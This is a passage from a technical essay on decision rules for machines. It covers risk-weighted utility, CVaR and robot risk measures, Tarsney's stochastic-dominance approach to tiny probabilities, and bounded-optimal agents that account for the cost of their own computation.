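- A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and treats them as fixed, as it would treat another person's. It gives up the bonus. Buchak argues that waiting and then taking the million was never open to it, because its present self cannot choose for its later self.
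- A resolute agent decides to wait and take the million, and keeps to this decision even though it would by then prefer to gamble. It gets the bonus.

Buchak compares the sophisticated agent's two selves to two people who each act sensibly but end up with a result that both like less than an alternative. The result is unfortunate, but neither person has made a mistake. Buchak accepts that the theory therefore cannot be combined with both sophisticated choice and the view that rationality is a standard for an agent's conduct over time.

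The defence is weak for a machine because its designer is responsible for it both before and after the draw and loses the bonus either way. Resolute choice suits machines better than people because a designer can work out a complete plan in advance and have the machine carry it out, although finding that plan is difficult.

### Independence and backward induction

The usual way to plan a long series of decisions is backward induction. Starting from the last decisions, the agent finds the best option at each, replaces the decision with the value of that option, and works back to the start. This method requires that a choice that is best at a late stage remain best when the agent mixes it with everything else that might have happened. Independence guarantees that it will, but the ticket example violates Independence.

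Backward induction takes far less computation than comparing complete plans. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions in turn, each between two options, and after each one a chance event with two results determines what it faces next. The decision tree has 349,525 points at which the agent might have to choose, and backward induction visits each of them once. An agent that compared complete plans would have to consider 2^1023 of them.

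This method relies on the principle that every part of a best plan is itself best. Gilbert and Spanjaard show in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility* that any rule that allows the Allais choices must break this principle. They study a related rule that scores options in pairs and can rank them in a cycle. Under this rule, finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. In their proof, each decision in the tree sets one variable of a 3-SAT problem to true or false. But if the agent may choose at random between options, linear programming finds the best plan in polynomial time.

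Gilbert and Spanjaard also report the matching result for rank-dependent utility, which Jeantet and Spanjaard proved in 2008. It is NP-hard to find the plan that is best as seen from the start, which is the plan a resolute agent needs. This holds for rank-dependent utility in general but not for every risk function, since the problem is easy when r(p) = p. *Computing rank dependent utility in graphical models for sequential decision problems* offers algorithms for the problem and says that its computational difficulty has considerably slowed the practical use of these rules.

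A sophisticated agent can still use backward induction, because it takes its later choices as given. It plans quickly, but may end up with a stochastically dominated plan. The other reply protects the agent from such plans but makes planning intractable. Jeantet, Perny and Spanjaard's *Sequential Decision Making with Rank Dependent Utility* looks for a compromise between a plan's value at the start and the agent's temptation to abandon it later.

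Weighted expected utility avoids this conflict. It gives each outcome a weight, w, as well as a utility, and scores an option by its average utility divided by its average w. Gilbert and Spanjaard show that this rule allows the Allais choices, and that an agent can find the best plan by running backward induction several times with adjusted utilities. Their faster method took less than a second on trees with 349,525 decision points. But the weights depend on the outcomes themselves rather than their rank. A designer who chose weights to make the agent refuse long shots would have to justify them, just as they would have to justify a ceiling on utility.

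Evaluating a single option is easy under any of these rules. For a rank-dependent rule, a machine only has to sort the outcomes and add up the terms. But combining options is harder than under expected utility, even if the agent values money at face value. In the first section's example of two contracts on one coin, the first pays +60 or −50 and the second pays −40 or +50. With r(p) = p², they are worth −22.5 and −17.5 separately, but together they pay 20 or nothing and are worth +5. An agent that judged each alone would wrongly reject both. With 50 linked contracts, it cannot rely on separate judgements and again faces 2^50 combinations.

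Briggs makes the related complaint that a risk-weighted agent cannot simplify a decision by replacing part of it with a fixed value. Buchak replies that some simplifications still work. In Briggs's example, a frozen yoghurt may be cursed and may come with a topping. Every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one, so the agent can evaluate the two groups separately. It cannot do this if it groups the outcomes by topping, because those groups overlap in rank.

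### Conditional value at risk

Robots already use a simpler rank-based rule called conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst α share of outcomes. With α at 5%, a robot judges a plan by its average result in the worst 5% of cases. CVaR is equivalent to using a risk function that is zero up to p = 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1.

An agent that uses CVaR at 5% ignores the long-shot prize however large it is, because the prize lies among the best outcomes. It counts the rare loss in the hazard at twenty times its usual weight:

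| Rule | Long-shot offer | Same offer with a prize of 10^34 | Repeated hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | +99 | About +10^18 | −9 |
| r(p) = p² | Just above −1 | +99 | −19 |
| CVaR at 5% | −1 | −1 | −199 |

CVaR passes these tests by ignoring most of what could happen. It gives zero value to an option with a 94% chance of a million units and a 6% chance of nothing, so the agent would not give up anything for it. CVaR by itself is therefore too drastic to count as an amendment. A designer can mix it with the ordinary average, but this makes long shots attractive again. If the average has more than 1% of the total weight, the agent accepts the original offer.

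Robot designers often use a chance constraint instead, a cap on the probability of failure. For example, a robot may choose any route with a collision risk below 5%. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) consider a chance constraint suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions. It does not work when failures differ in severity, because it limits only their probability. If the cap is 10^-10, each machine may take the shortcut in the repeated hazard, as it would with a probability threshold.

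They illustrate the point with value at risk, which is the lowest cost that a plan has at most a given probability of exceeding. One plan has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another has a cost of 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with the same probabilities. For a probability of 30%, the values at risk are 2 and 1.99, so a robot that minimises value at risk picks the second plan. CVaR is the average cost in the worst 30% of cases, which is 2.67 for the first plan and about 6.7 billion for the second, so a robot that minimises CVaR picks the first.

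CVaR can also be easier to optimise than a chance constraint. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) replaces a chance constraint with CVaR because the chance constraint makes the optimisation intractable, while CVaR keeps it convex. In a convex problem, a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. This helps with the linked contracts if the agent values money at face value and can buy any fraction of each contract. If it must accept or reject whole contracts, the choice is still combinatorial.

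### Axioms for robots

Majumdar and Pavone ask what any sensible measure of risk for a robot should be like. They imagine an agency that requires the robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover possible costs, and propose six axioms for the size of the deposit:

- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another in every case, its deposit is at least as large.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost raises the deposit by the same amount.
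- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: two robots together never need more than the sum of their separate deposits.
- Comonotone additivity: if two robots' costs rise and fall together, their deposits simply add up.
- Law invariance: equal probabilities of equal costs require equal deposits.

A measure satisfies all six if and only if it is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. These measures include the ordinary average, the worst case and, for an agent that values money at its face value, r(p) = p². Value at risk fails subadditivity. Adding the variance to the average cost, as is commonly done, fails even monotonicity. With four equally likely events, it ranks costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 as better than costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 because they are less spread out.

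The axioms justify CVaR and its mixtures without reference to muggers or long shots. But they do not determine the weights and they allow plain expected cost, which treats long shots as expected utility does. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity and comonotone additivity suit low-level tasks such as keeping a robot upright, where the parts of the cost cannot be run separately.

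### Planning with CVaR

Like Buchak's rule, CVaR can be inconsistent over time. Suppose a fair coin toss sets a robot's stake at 2 or 10, and the robot then has a 1/3 chance of losing the stake and a 2/3 chance of gaining the same amount. Take CVaR to be the average result in the worst two-thirds of cases. After the toss, it is zero for either stake. Before the toss, it is -2, because the worst two-thirds of cases include both possible losses but only the smaller gain. A designer who accepts only plans with a CVaR of at least zero would therefore reject this plan before the toss, even knowing that it will be acceptable afterward however the coin lands.

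Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying a risk measure one step at a time, to the next cost plus the measured risk of everything after it. This restores backward induction but makes the total harder to interpret. It can also make a robot extremely cautious. If the robot uses CVaR at 5% for ten steps in a row, it can give all its weight to a series of events with a probability of about one in ten trillion.

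Other researchers keep the CVaR of the total result but have the planner track extra information. One method tracks the reward so far, which has an unlimited range. Another, from 2015, tracks only the current risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. For example, an agent concerned with the worst 5% overall might consider the worst 20% after a bad event and the worst 1% after a good one. Many later methods built on this idea until, in 2023, Hau and colleagues found cases where it gives the wrong plan.

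Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain the failure. The step-by-step calculation assigns risk levels to later situations, and when these are inconsistent with the true worst cases of the whole plan, it makes the plan look better than it is. They also construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting risk level, whatever algorithm the designer uses. They advise training a separate policy for each level of caution that matters.

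*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) uses exponential utility, for which backward induction still works, to generate candidate plans. The method finds the best plan under exponential utility for each degree of caution, then picks the one that scores best on the measure the designer wants. In a stock-control problem, this left only 20 plans to compare. The best of these candidates may not be the best plan overall.

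Robots that steer around obstacles mostly avoid the problem by looking only a short way ahead. *RCSP* (2026) simulates many futures for each speed and direction a robot might choose, and scores each choice by average progress minus a penalty for the riskiest share of those futures. *DR2-MPPI* (2026) penalises a path when the CVaR of its obstacle risk exceeds a limit. These methods are quick enough to control a moving robot, but they can weight only the outcomes that appear in their samples. They would nearly always miss a loss as rare as the one in the repeated hazard.

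## Rejecting only stochastically dominated options

Under Buchak's rule, bounded utility and most of the other repairs, an agent should never choose a stochastically dominated option. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes that rationality requires nothing more, so an agent may choose any option that is not stochastically dominated by another available option.

As before, one option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Tarsney's example uses two tickets for one toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads and nothing on tails. The dominant Tails ticket pays $2 on tails and nothing on heads.

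| Chance of winning at least | $0 | $1 | $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Tails ticket | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The Tails ticket dominates, even though the Heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads. Taking the Heads ticket is hard to justify because, whatever sum a person hopes to win, the Tails ticket gives at least as good a chance of winning it. The requirement is therefore much less controversial than Independence or Continuity, and some of the threshold rules lost support because they violate it.

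As a complete theory, though, this rule looks far too weak. A dominant option always has the higher expected value when expected values are finite, but the reverse is seldom true. The rule lets someone prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 lives to a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because the first option is slightly more likely to save at least 10.

### Adding the rest of the world

Tarsney answers that agents rarely face such gambles in isolation. The total value in the world is the result of an agent's choice plus everything else of value, and an agent who cares about that total is very unsure how much else there is. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty. It must be independent of which option the agent picks and of how that option turns out.

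Suppose an agent can do nothing or take a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Taken alone, neither option dominates: doing nothing is likelier to avoid a loss, and only the gamble can save two lives. Now let the value of everything else follow a Laplace distribution, which has a central peak and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its density is

β(x) = (1/2ρ) × e^(−|x|/ρ),

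where ρ sets the scale. Tarsney takes ρ to be about 167 lives, so the agent is 95% confident that everything else is worth between −500 and +500 lives.

Pick any total, such as −100 lives. The gamble affects whether the world reaches that total in only two cases:

- Everything else falls short of −100 by no more than two lives, and the gamble wins. The probability of this is 0.164%.
- Everything else reaches −100 with less than one life to spare, and the gamble loses. The probability of this is 0.083%.

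The gamble therefore raises the chance of a total of at least −100 by about 0.08 percentage points. It also raises the chance of reaching every other total, because the range in which a win helps is twice as wide as the range in which a loss hurts, and the density hardly changes over three lives. So the gamble now stochastically dominates doing nothing.

Tarsney proves more generally that a gamble dominates if the ratio of its expected upside to its expected downside is larger than the factor by which the background density can change across the range of possible payoffs. Here the expected upside is 0.5 × 2 = 1 life and the expected downside is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the ratio is 2. Over three lives the density changes by a factor of at most 1.02, so the gamble dominates.

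This result depends on the background's tails and its scale. Over any fixed distance, the density must shrink by no more than some fixed factor. Exponential tails just satisfy this condition, and heavier ones satisfy it too. Given such tails, stretching the distribution flattens it, so any option with a higher expected value dominates once the agent is uncertain enough.

A normal distribution fails the condition because its density falls more and more steeply. Suppose the background is normal with a standard deviation of 1,000 lives. The gamble then lowers the chance of reaching totals more than about 481 standard deviations below the mean, so it does not dominate. The chance of a total that low is less than 10^-50,000. This is awkward for a theory meant to free agents from tiny probabilities, because a probability this small can decide whether they must take an ordinary gamble.

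Tarsney gives three reasons to expect heavy enough tails. First, thinner tails would require an agent to be enormously more confident in one total than in another that differs by a single life, with no evidence to separate them. Second, there is no known upper limit on the size of the universe, and a prior that some cosmologists use for its volume has a very heavy tail. Third, an agent that gives any credence to a heavy-tailed distribution ends up with heavy tails overall. This last argument shows only that there is some limit to how steeply the density falls, and an agent that is nearly certain about the background could still have a density that falls very steeply.

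In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues independently that the evidence supports a distribution resembling the Cauchy, whose tails are so heavy that it has no average. Every option's expected value is then undefined, but an agent can still check whether one option stochastically dominates another.

### Where the requirement runs out

Dominance follows expected value much less closely when the advantage of an option comes from a small chance of a large prize. Tarsney keeps the 50% chance of causing one death and the same background, and varies the chance of success:

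| Lives saved on success | Chance needed for a higher expected value | Chance needed to dominate doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

With the larger prize, the chance of success has to be twelve times what expected value requires.

An agent might give up the value of one life for certain in exchange for a probability p of an enormous prize. This loss lowers the chance of reaching a given total value by the probability that the value of everything else exceeds that total by less than one life. Near the peak of the distribution of that value, this probability is roughly 1 divided by the spread, measured in lives. The prize, however large, can raise the chance of reaching any total by at most p. If p is well below 1 divided by the spread, no prize can make the gamble dominate declining it.

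Tarsney measures the spread by the shortest interval that has a 50% chance of containing the true value, and thinks this interval is at least 10^9 lives wide for the whole universe. With that spread, gambles with less than about a one-in-a-billion chance of success cannot dominate saving one life for certain. Even a prize of 10^52 lives barely changes this limit. The true spread is probably larger, which would lower the limit, but Tarsney finds it plausible that an agent may turn down a gamble with a probability of around 10^-30.

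Unlike ε, this limit comes from the agent's evidence about the world, so someone who had never heard of Pascal's mugging would have reason to accept it. It also varies with how much the agent has to give up, and is a thousand times lower if the agent has to give up only a thousandth of a life. Below the limit, the agent may accept or refuse the gamble.

### The test decisions

Without background uncertainty, the agent may accept or refuse the long-shot offer, because refusing gives a better chance of ending with at least 0 and accepting gives the only chance of the prize. The agent may also take or refuse the shortcut in the repeated hazard, since the shortcut is more likely to bring at least 1 unit. Even when applied to the fleet's whole day as a single choice, the rule permits every machine to take the shortcut, because there is about one chance in 22,000 that no machine suffers the loss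 and the fleet gains 10^12 units.

A Laplace background changes this. Where the cost or gain is 1 unit and the stakes are far larger than ρ, the test is whether the small probability exceeds 1/ρ. The agent must accept the long-shot offer once ρ is above about 10^16 units, and must refuse the shortcut once ρ is above about 10^11:

| Scale of the background (ρ) | Long-shot offer | Repeated hazard |
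|---|---|---|
| None | Either | Either |
| 10^9 units | Either | Either |
| 10^12 units | Either | Must refuse the shortcut |
| 10^17 units | Must accept | Must refuse the shortcut |

With ρ at 10^12, the agent must avoid the hazard but may turn down the long shot, which is what most people would want. Grouping independent choices, which caused trouble for thresholds, makes no difference with this background. If refusing the shortcut once is dominant, refusing it a million times is too. Repetition can't make the long shot dominant either, because each acceptance multiplies the chance of a very low total by the same factor, slightly above 1.

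Which row applies depends on how much a unit is worth. If a unit is worth one life, a spread of 10^9 lives is 10^9 units, and the agent may make either choice. If a unit is worth a millionth of a life, the same spread is 10^15 units, and the agent gets both cases right. If a unit is worth a billionth of a life, the spread is 10^18 units, and the agent has to accept the long shot.

### Too permissive and too demanding

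Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to replace expected value entirely with dominance, and prefers to keep dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. Dominance works well in those cases. Expected value cannot distinguish the St Petersburg game from a version that pays $1 more on every result, but dominance favours the improved version and still lets an agent choose a certain $100 over either game. The same holds for the Pasadena game and a version with every prize $1 higher.

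Tarsney also offers the result to people who want to keep the standard axioms. Those axioms already forbid dominated choices, so an agent with a wide enough background must rank ordinary gambles almost exactly by expected value, however risk-averse its utility function is. This also holds for Buchak's rule, and for bounded utility if utility keeps increasing toward its bound. It extends Thoma and Weisberg's point about background risk. A machine whose utility levels off near a million takes the shortcut when it considers the hazard alone, but must refuse it if its utility depends on a total with a background scale of 10^12.

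Tarsney thinks the more serious worry is that the theory demands too much. An agent with a very wide background must accept some gambles that look like Pascal's mugging, including ones with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Tarsney replies that the case for avoiding dominated options is far stronger than anyone's intuitions about long shots, so we should treat these results as a discovery. This reply is reasonable if the background has the required shape. But the demand to accept these gambles depends on that shape as well as on the argument for dominance, and the argument does not establish the shape.

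### Distant galaxies and narrow goals

It seems strange that whether someone should take a risk can depend on how unsure they are about the welfare of creatures in distant galaxies. Bounded utility has a similar problem. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* lists this kind of dependence among the drawbacks of refusing to let tiny chances of huge prizes determine what we should do.

Tarsney replies with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. Methuselah can choose 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 years and a 90% chance of none. With nothing else at stake, either choice seems reasonable. Tarsney then adds a box that will later give Methuselah a random number of happy or unhappy years, drawn from a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10,000. The safe option now gives him only a 50% chance of at least 100 years in total,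 while the gamble gives him a 50.16% chance. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching any other total, so he has no reason left to prefer the safe option.

Tarsney argues that someone who wants the world to contain as much welfare as possible is in the same position, with distant lives in place of the box. This is convincing for an agent that cares about the total, but less so for one that cares about the difference its own choice makes, as under Barrett's preferred rule, because that agent ignores the contents of the box.

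Many machines would also lack the necessary uncertainty. Suppose a delivery machine's goal is for its depot to deliver as many parcels as possible today. The other vans' total could be zero but not negative. If the machine can either deliver one parcel for certain or take a route with a 99% chance of delivering three, only the first option guarantees that the depot delivers at least one. The rule therefore lets the machine choose the single parcel, however uncertain it is about the other vans.

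Tarsney suggests that even a purely self-interested agent should give some credence to heavy tails. That does not help a machine whose goal is a count with a known minimum. A designer could invent a background for the machine, but choosing a scale of 10^12 over 10^17 would be as arbitrary as choosing ε. The machines in the fleet cannot serve as one another's background either, because they all run the same rule and their choices are therefore not independent.

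If the universe is infinite and contains infinite value whatever the agent does, adding up totals may no longer make sense. Tarsney has no full answer to this problem, but points out that expected value fares at least as badly.

### A minimum requirement

Tarsney's later article on background uncertainty, in *Noûs*, has the more cautious title *Expected Value, to a Point*, according to Tarsney's list of publications. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, now treats avoiding dominated options as a minimum requirement. An agent may maximise a bounded utility function or leave some options unranked, but it may not prefer a St Petersburg-like game to every one of the game's possible prizes.

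The book also answers the first section's money pump, in which an agent with unranked options trades A for B and then B for a worse version of A. Tarsney now requires an agent's intentions to rule out any step that belongs only to dominated plans. The agent may still swap A for B, but must then intend to keep B. This is close to Thornley's policy for the same pump.

Tarsney applies the theory to a donor with $3,500, roughly what it costs to save one life through vitamin A supplements. Spending the money on preventing human extinction instead would have a minute chance of succeeding. Some of Tarsney's estimates of that chance are high enough for the extinction work to dominate and others are too low, though he thinks it likely that it does. But someone who might conceivably be carrying an unknown and deadly pathogen does not have to wear full protective equipment to work every day, because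 the chance of preventing extinction that way is too small relative to the inconvenience.

### What an agent has to compute

Under expected utility, an agent reduces each option to a single number. To test for dominance, it needs the full distributions of the options and the background, and must compare the options at every possible total. This is quick for two simple gambles, but 1,000 options give about 500,000 pairs to compare. Tarsney's general result gives a faster check that uses only the expected upside, the expected downside and the steepness of the background. But a gamble that fails this check may still dominate, and the steepness is hard to estimate because it can depend on totals that nobody will ever observe.

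An agent can skip the comparisons by choosing the option with the highest expected value, which is never dominated if the values are finite. Dominance depends only on the order of the possible levels of wealth, so for the linked contracts the agent can ignore the logarithm and maximize expected wealth. It does this by accepting every contract that pays a positive amount on average, which takes 50 evaluations and gives a set that no other set dominates.

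That set may be very bad by the agent's own utility function. In the first section's example with two contracts on one coin, accepting both leaves the agent with 120 or 100, which dominates keeping 100 for certain. So the rule forbids rejecting both. But it permits accepting only the first contract, which leaves 160 or 50, even though this has lower expected logarithmic utility than rejecting both.

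A machine must also choose a single action, and the rule often permits several. If it picks the permitted option with the highest expected value, it accepts every long shot. A designer could instead have it discard dominated options and then apply a threshold of 10^-10 to the rest. With a background scale of 10^12, this machine refuses both the shortcut and the long-shot offer. But adding an option that the machine does not choose can still change its choice, because the new option may dominate the previous choice and the threshold rule may then select a third option.

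## Charging the agent for its own computation

An agent whose calculations reduce its utility can still maximise expected utility if it takes that loss into account. It then compares programs for choosing acts instead of comparing the acts directly. A program's expected utility depends on the acts it will select and on the utility lost by running it, so a quick program that usually selects a good act can have higher expected utility than a slow one that always selects the best act.

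The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1952 that "less good methods" may sometimes be preferable because calculation takes time and effort. In 1971 he distinguished ideal rationality, which he called type I, from type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, explains the difference with chess. An ideal player makes the best move however much calculation it takes to find, while a type II player with a minute for each move runs whichever minute of calculation leads to the best choice.

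Expected-utility theory can account for the effort of thinking without a new rule of choice. As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, the theory ranks acts and does not tell agents to calculate anything. Someone at a junction can turn left, turn right, or stop and work out which turn is better. If working it out takes effort, one of the two turns generally has a higher expected utility than stopping to calculate. But a real agent may not know which turn that is, so a useful theory has to include what the agent believes about its own calculations.

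### Paying for a machine's work

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, built these beliefs into a formal model. The agent chooses a Turing machine, which receives an input and outputs an action. A computational decision problem consists of:

- a set S of states of the world, a set T of possible inputs, and a set A of actions;
- a probability Pr(s, t) for each state s and input t;
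- a set of machines to choose from;
- an output function O(M, s, t), the action that machine M takes on input t in state s;
- a complexity function C(M, s, t), a whole number that measures the cost of running M;
- a utility function u(s, t, a, c), which depends on the action a and the complexity c.

The expected utility of a machine is then

EU(M) = Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)),

where the sum runs over all states and inputs. Complexity can stand for running time, memory, the size of the machine, or how hard the machine is to think of.

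An agent may not know whether a number is prime or how long a given machine takes to test it, even though both are matters of fact. The model therefore includes some mathematically impossible states, such as those in which a number that is not prime counts as prime.

In Halpern and Pass's main example, an agent gets a number below 2^40 and must say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns 10 units and passing earns 1. A machine that runs for more than 2^20 steps, about a million, loses 10. Suppose that a wrong answer also loses 10, and that the number is equally likely to be prime or not:

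| Machine | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always passes | 1 |
| Always answers "not prime" | 0 |
| Divides by the 25 primes below 100, and answers "prime" if none goes in exactly | 9.1 |
| Runs a complete test that misses the deadline | 0 |

The third machine is right about almost every prime. It is also right about 91% of the other numbers, since most of them have a small factor. Its expected utility is therefore ½ × 10 + ½ × (0.914 × 10 − 0.086 × 10), or about 9.1. It makes mistakes that the complete test would avoid, but it is a much better choice.

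The agent must choose its machine before it sees the number. Otherwise the best machine would be one that prints the right answer without computing it.

Halpern and Pass also use the model to calculate the value of a better algorithm. In this example, learning a fast and fully reliable test adds only 0.9 if the quick test is already available. They put the gain at almost 9 because they expected the best machine without such a test to be worth little more than 1.

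Their other example is a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. It contains a secret number worth $1,000,000 to the agent. An agent with time for 2^20 attempts has about a one-in-a-million chance of opening the safe, so trying is worth about 95 cents. If it learns the first 20 digits, it is certain to succeed. Under the ordinary theory, those digits are worth nothing because they give no information about the secret number.

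Charging an agent for computation can also make some apparent biases reasonable. Suppose an agent has to guess which of two equally likely claims is true. It can read any number of reports, each 70% reliable. A correct guess adds 1 unit of utility, and each report it reads subtracts 0.01. If the agent settles on a number in advance, it should read 11, which gives it a 92% chance of being right. Reading two more would raise that chance by 1.6 percentage points, which adds 0.016 units of expected utility but subtracts 0.02. The agent therefore ignores the twelfth report and all later ones, whatever they contain. Halpern and Pass explain people's attachment to first impressions in this way.

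### A machine with a fixed number of states

Another approach limits computation without charging for it. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) models the agent as a finite automaton, a machine that has a fixed number of states and remembers only which one it is in.

The economist Andrea Wilson had already studied automata that gather evidence about an unchanging world and then make one decision. She found that the best automaton ignores all but the two most informative signals and rarely leaves a state at either end of its range. Two such automata that start in neighbouring states can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

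Halpern and colleagues model a world that is either good or bad in each round and switches between the two with a small probability π. The agent can play safe and get 0, or take a risk and get x_G > 0 if the world is good and x_B < 0 if it is bad. It never sees these payoffs, but after a risky round it receives a signal that depends on the state of the world. It receives no signal after a safe round.

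The automaton has states numbered from 0 to N. In state 0 it chooses the safe action, but with probability p_exp it moves to state 1 to explore. In every other state it chooses the risky action. A strong good signal then moves it up one state with probability r_u, and a strong bad signal moves it down one with probability r_d. Weak signals leave the state unchanged.

An agent with perfect knowledge would take the risk only in good rounds. The world is good half the time, so this agent would average x_G/2. Halpern and colleagues proved that their automaton's average payoff approaches x_G/2 as N grows, provided that N × π and π/p_exp both approach zero. This means the world must rarely change in the time the automaton needs to move through its states, and must change much less often than the automaton explores.

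Small automata also do well. In one test, π was 0.001, the payoffs were +1 and −1, and four signals had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the good state and the same probabilities in reverse order in the bad state. A five-state automaton averaged more than 0.4 and a two-state automaton more than 0.15, out of a possible 0.5.

The two-state result follows from how often the automaton takes the risk. It stops taking risks when it receives the fourth signal, which has a probability of 0.1 in good rounds and 0.4 in bad ones. If it explores with probability 0.2, it spends 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) = 2/3 of a long good period taking the risk, and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3 of a long bad one. Its average payoff is ½ × 2/3 − ½ × 1/3, or about 0.17. With more states, the automaton can wait for several bad signals before it stops.

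Halpern and colleagues could not find the best automaton for a given number of states. The automaton also cannot choose its own exploration rate or decide which signals count as strong, so someone has to do this for it.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian give that job to the designer. They call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program that its hardware can run would do better in the environments the designer expects. In symbols, the best program is

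l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run,

where V is the average utility of what happens when M runs l, weighted by the probability of each environment in the set E. A perfectly rational agent would maximise over all ways of responding to observations, including those that no machine could carry out in time.

A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves but lose every game on time. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them has the highest expected score under tournament rules. Any such program is bounded-optimal, even if it often misses the best move.

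The utility function is part of the designer's problem, and the agent does not need to represent it. Icard (2023) similarly holds in *Resource Rationality* that a theorist can assess behaviour by probabilities and utilities that need not be the agent's own. A five-state automaton can therefore be a good solution to a decision problem without calculating any expected utility.

Russell and Subramanian proved some designs optimal for simple tasks such as sorting mail. The sorter has several neural networks for reading postcodes, and the slower ones are more accurate. If the next letter's arrival time is known, the sorter should run the most accurate network that can finish in time. If utility falls by c each second, it should run the network with the highest q − ct, where q is the network's quality and t its running time. If letters arrive unpredictably, it may do better to run several networks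 in order of accuracy and use the best answer it has when the next letter comes. In a simulation with about six letters a minute, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7%.

Because V is an average, hard menus that occur rarely have little effect on it, which avoids the objection to worst-case analysis discussed with Camara's theorems. Likewise, the best program may break the axioms if money pumps are rare and consistency takes a lot of computation. This is a better justification for breaking them than most of the other repairs have, because the designer still maximises expected utility over the programs that could run.

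### The regress

Choosing the best program can be harder than the original decision. Thorstad's *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) illustrates this with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. They can choose an amount immediately or think first. If thinking takes time or effort, they should also choose how to think, then how to make that choice, and so on without end.

Russell and Subramanian accept that deciding which calculations to run is often harder than the decision those calculations serve. Their eight-megabyte computer could hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their agent also needs computation to work out the probability that each machine will finish in time and the probability that its answer will be right. They suggest in *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) that a theory could also charge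 agents for thinking up alternatives. That would make the account more complete, but it would lengthen the series of decisions about what to compute without ending it.

Philosophers and economists have tried several ways to stop the regress. Barton Lipman showed that, under certain conditions, the series of ever larger decision problems converges to a limit, where one can look for the best option. Thorstad objects that such limits, which may lie beyond infinitely many levels, have little to do with the problems limited agents face. Jon Elster proposed that an agent should at some point stop deliberating and accept a good enough option. Thorstad replies that nothing guarantees a good enough result, and that an agent may need to deliberate about what counts as good enough.

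Thorstad responds to the paradox by judging each level separately. An act is rational if it is the best act available, and a way of deciding is rational if it is the best way of deciding after accounting for the time and effort it takes. Someone who picks a hotel by a sensible shortcut may decide rationally and still book the wrong room. People can act on only the first few levels, so they never face the whole series. This removes the paradox, but it doesn't help a designer find a good program.

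A designer can search for the program in advance, on a bigger computer and with more time than the agent will have. The computation used in the search is then spread over every use of the program. If the search takes 10^18 steps and the resulting program saves a million steps per decision, the program will have saved as many steps as the search took after 10^12 decisions. The fleet in the repeated hazard makes that many decisions in a day.

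The designer can also accept a nearly optimal program. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that runs a series of procedures with time limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. On hardware four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program made for a particular pattern of deadlines, as long as it receives a signal when time is up. They also prove that, for tasks like the mail sorter's, a designer who learns the procedures from experience can, with high probability, get within a small, known distance of the optimum.

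This reply works well for agents that make many similar decisions. But designers have limited time too, and the proofs cover only simple agents that choose among fixed procedures. For a more complex machine, a designer can test a program and compare it with others, but usually cannot tell how far it is from the best one.

### Learning how long to reason

Designers can also obtain the policy by training. Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and every token (a word or piece of a word) they produce takes computation. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to begin each response with one of three labels, which set how long it would reason.

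For the first two-thirds of training, the reward for a correct answer depended on the label and the length:

| Label | Reward for a correct answer | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| NoThink | 1.3, falling by about 0.016% per token | 1,024 tokens |
| Short | 1.2, falling by about 0.006% per token | 3,000 tokens |
| Long | 1, whatever the length | No separate limit |

Wrong answers and answers that came after the limit received no reward. NoThink therefore earned the highest reward for limits up to about 800 tokens, Short for limits from there to about 3,000, and Long for limits beyond that.

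On a standard set of mathematics problems, the trained model used 41% fewer tokens than the original, and its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. It mostly chose NoThink for the easiest problems and Long for the hardest. It used 76% fewer tokens on easier school problems that were not in its training, but only 12% fewer on hard competition problems, where nearly every question needed long reasoning.

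An earlier version failed on a number puzzle called Countdown. Extra reasoning rarely solved a puzzle that a short attempt had missed, so the model had nothing to learn from and settled on a single label. The researchers also chose the rewards to keep the three labels distinct, not to measure the electricity or time a token uses. A designer who wanted to apply Good's idea strictly would have to base the rewards on those measurements.

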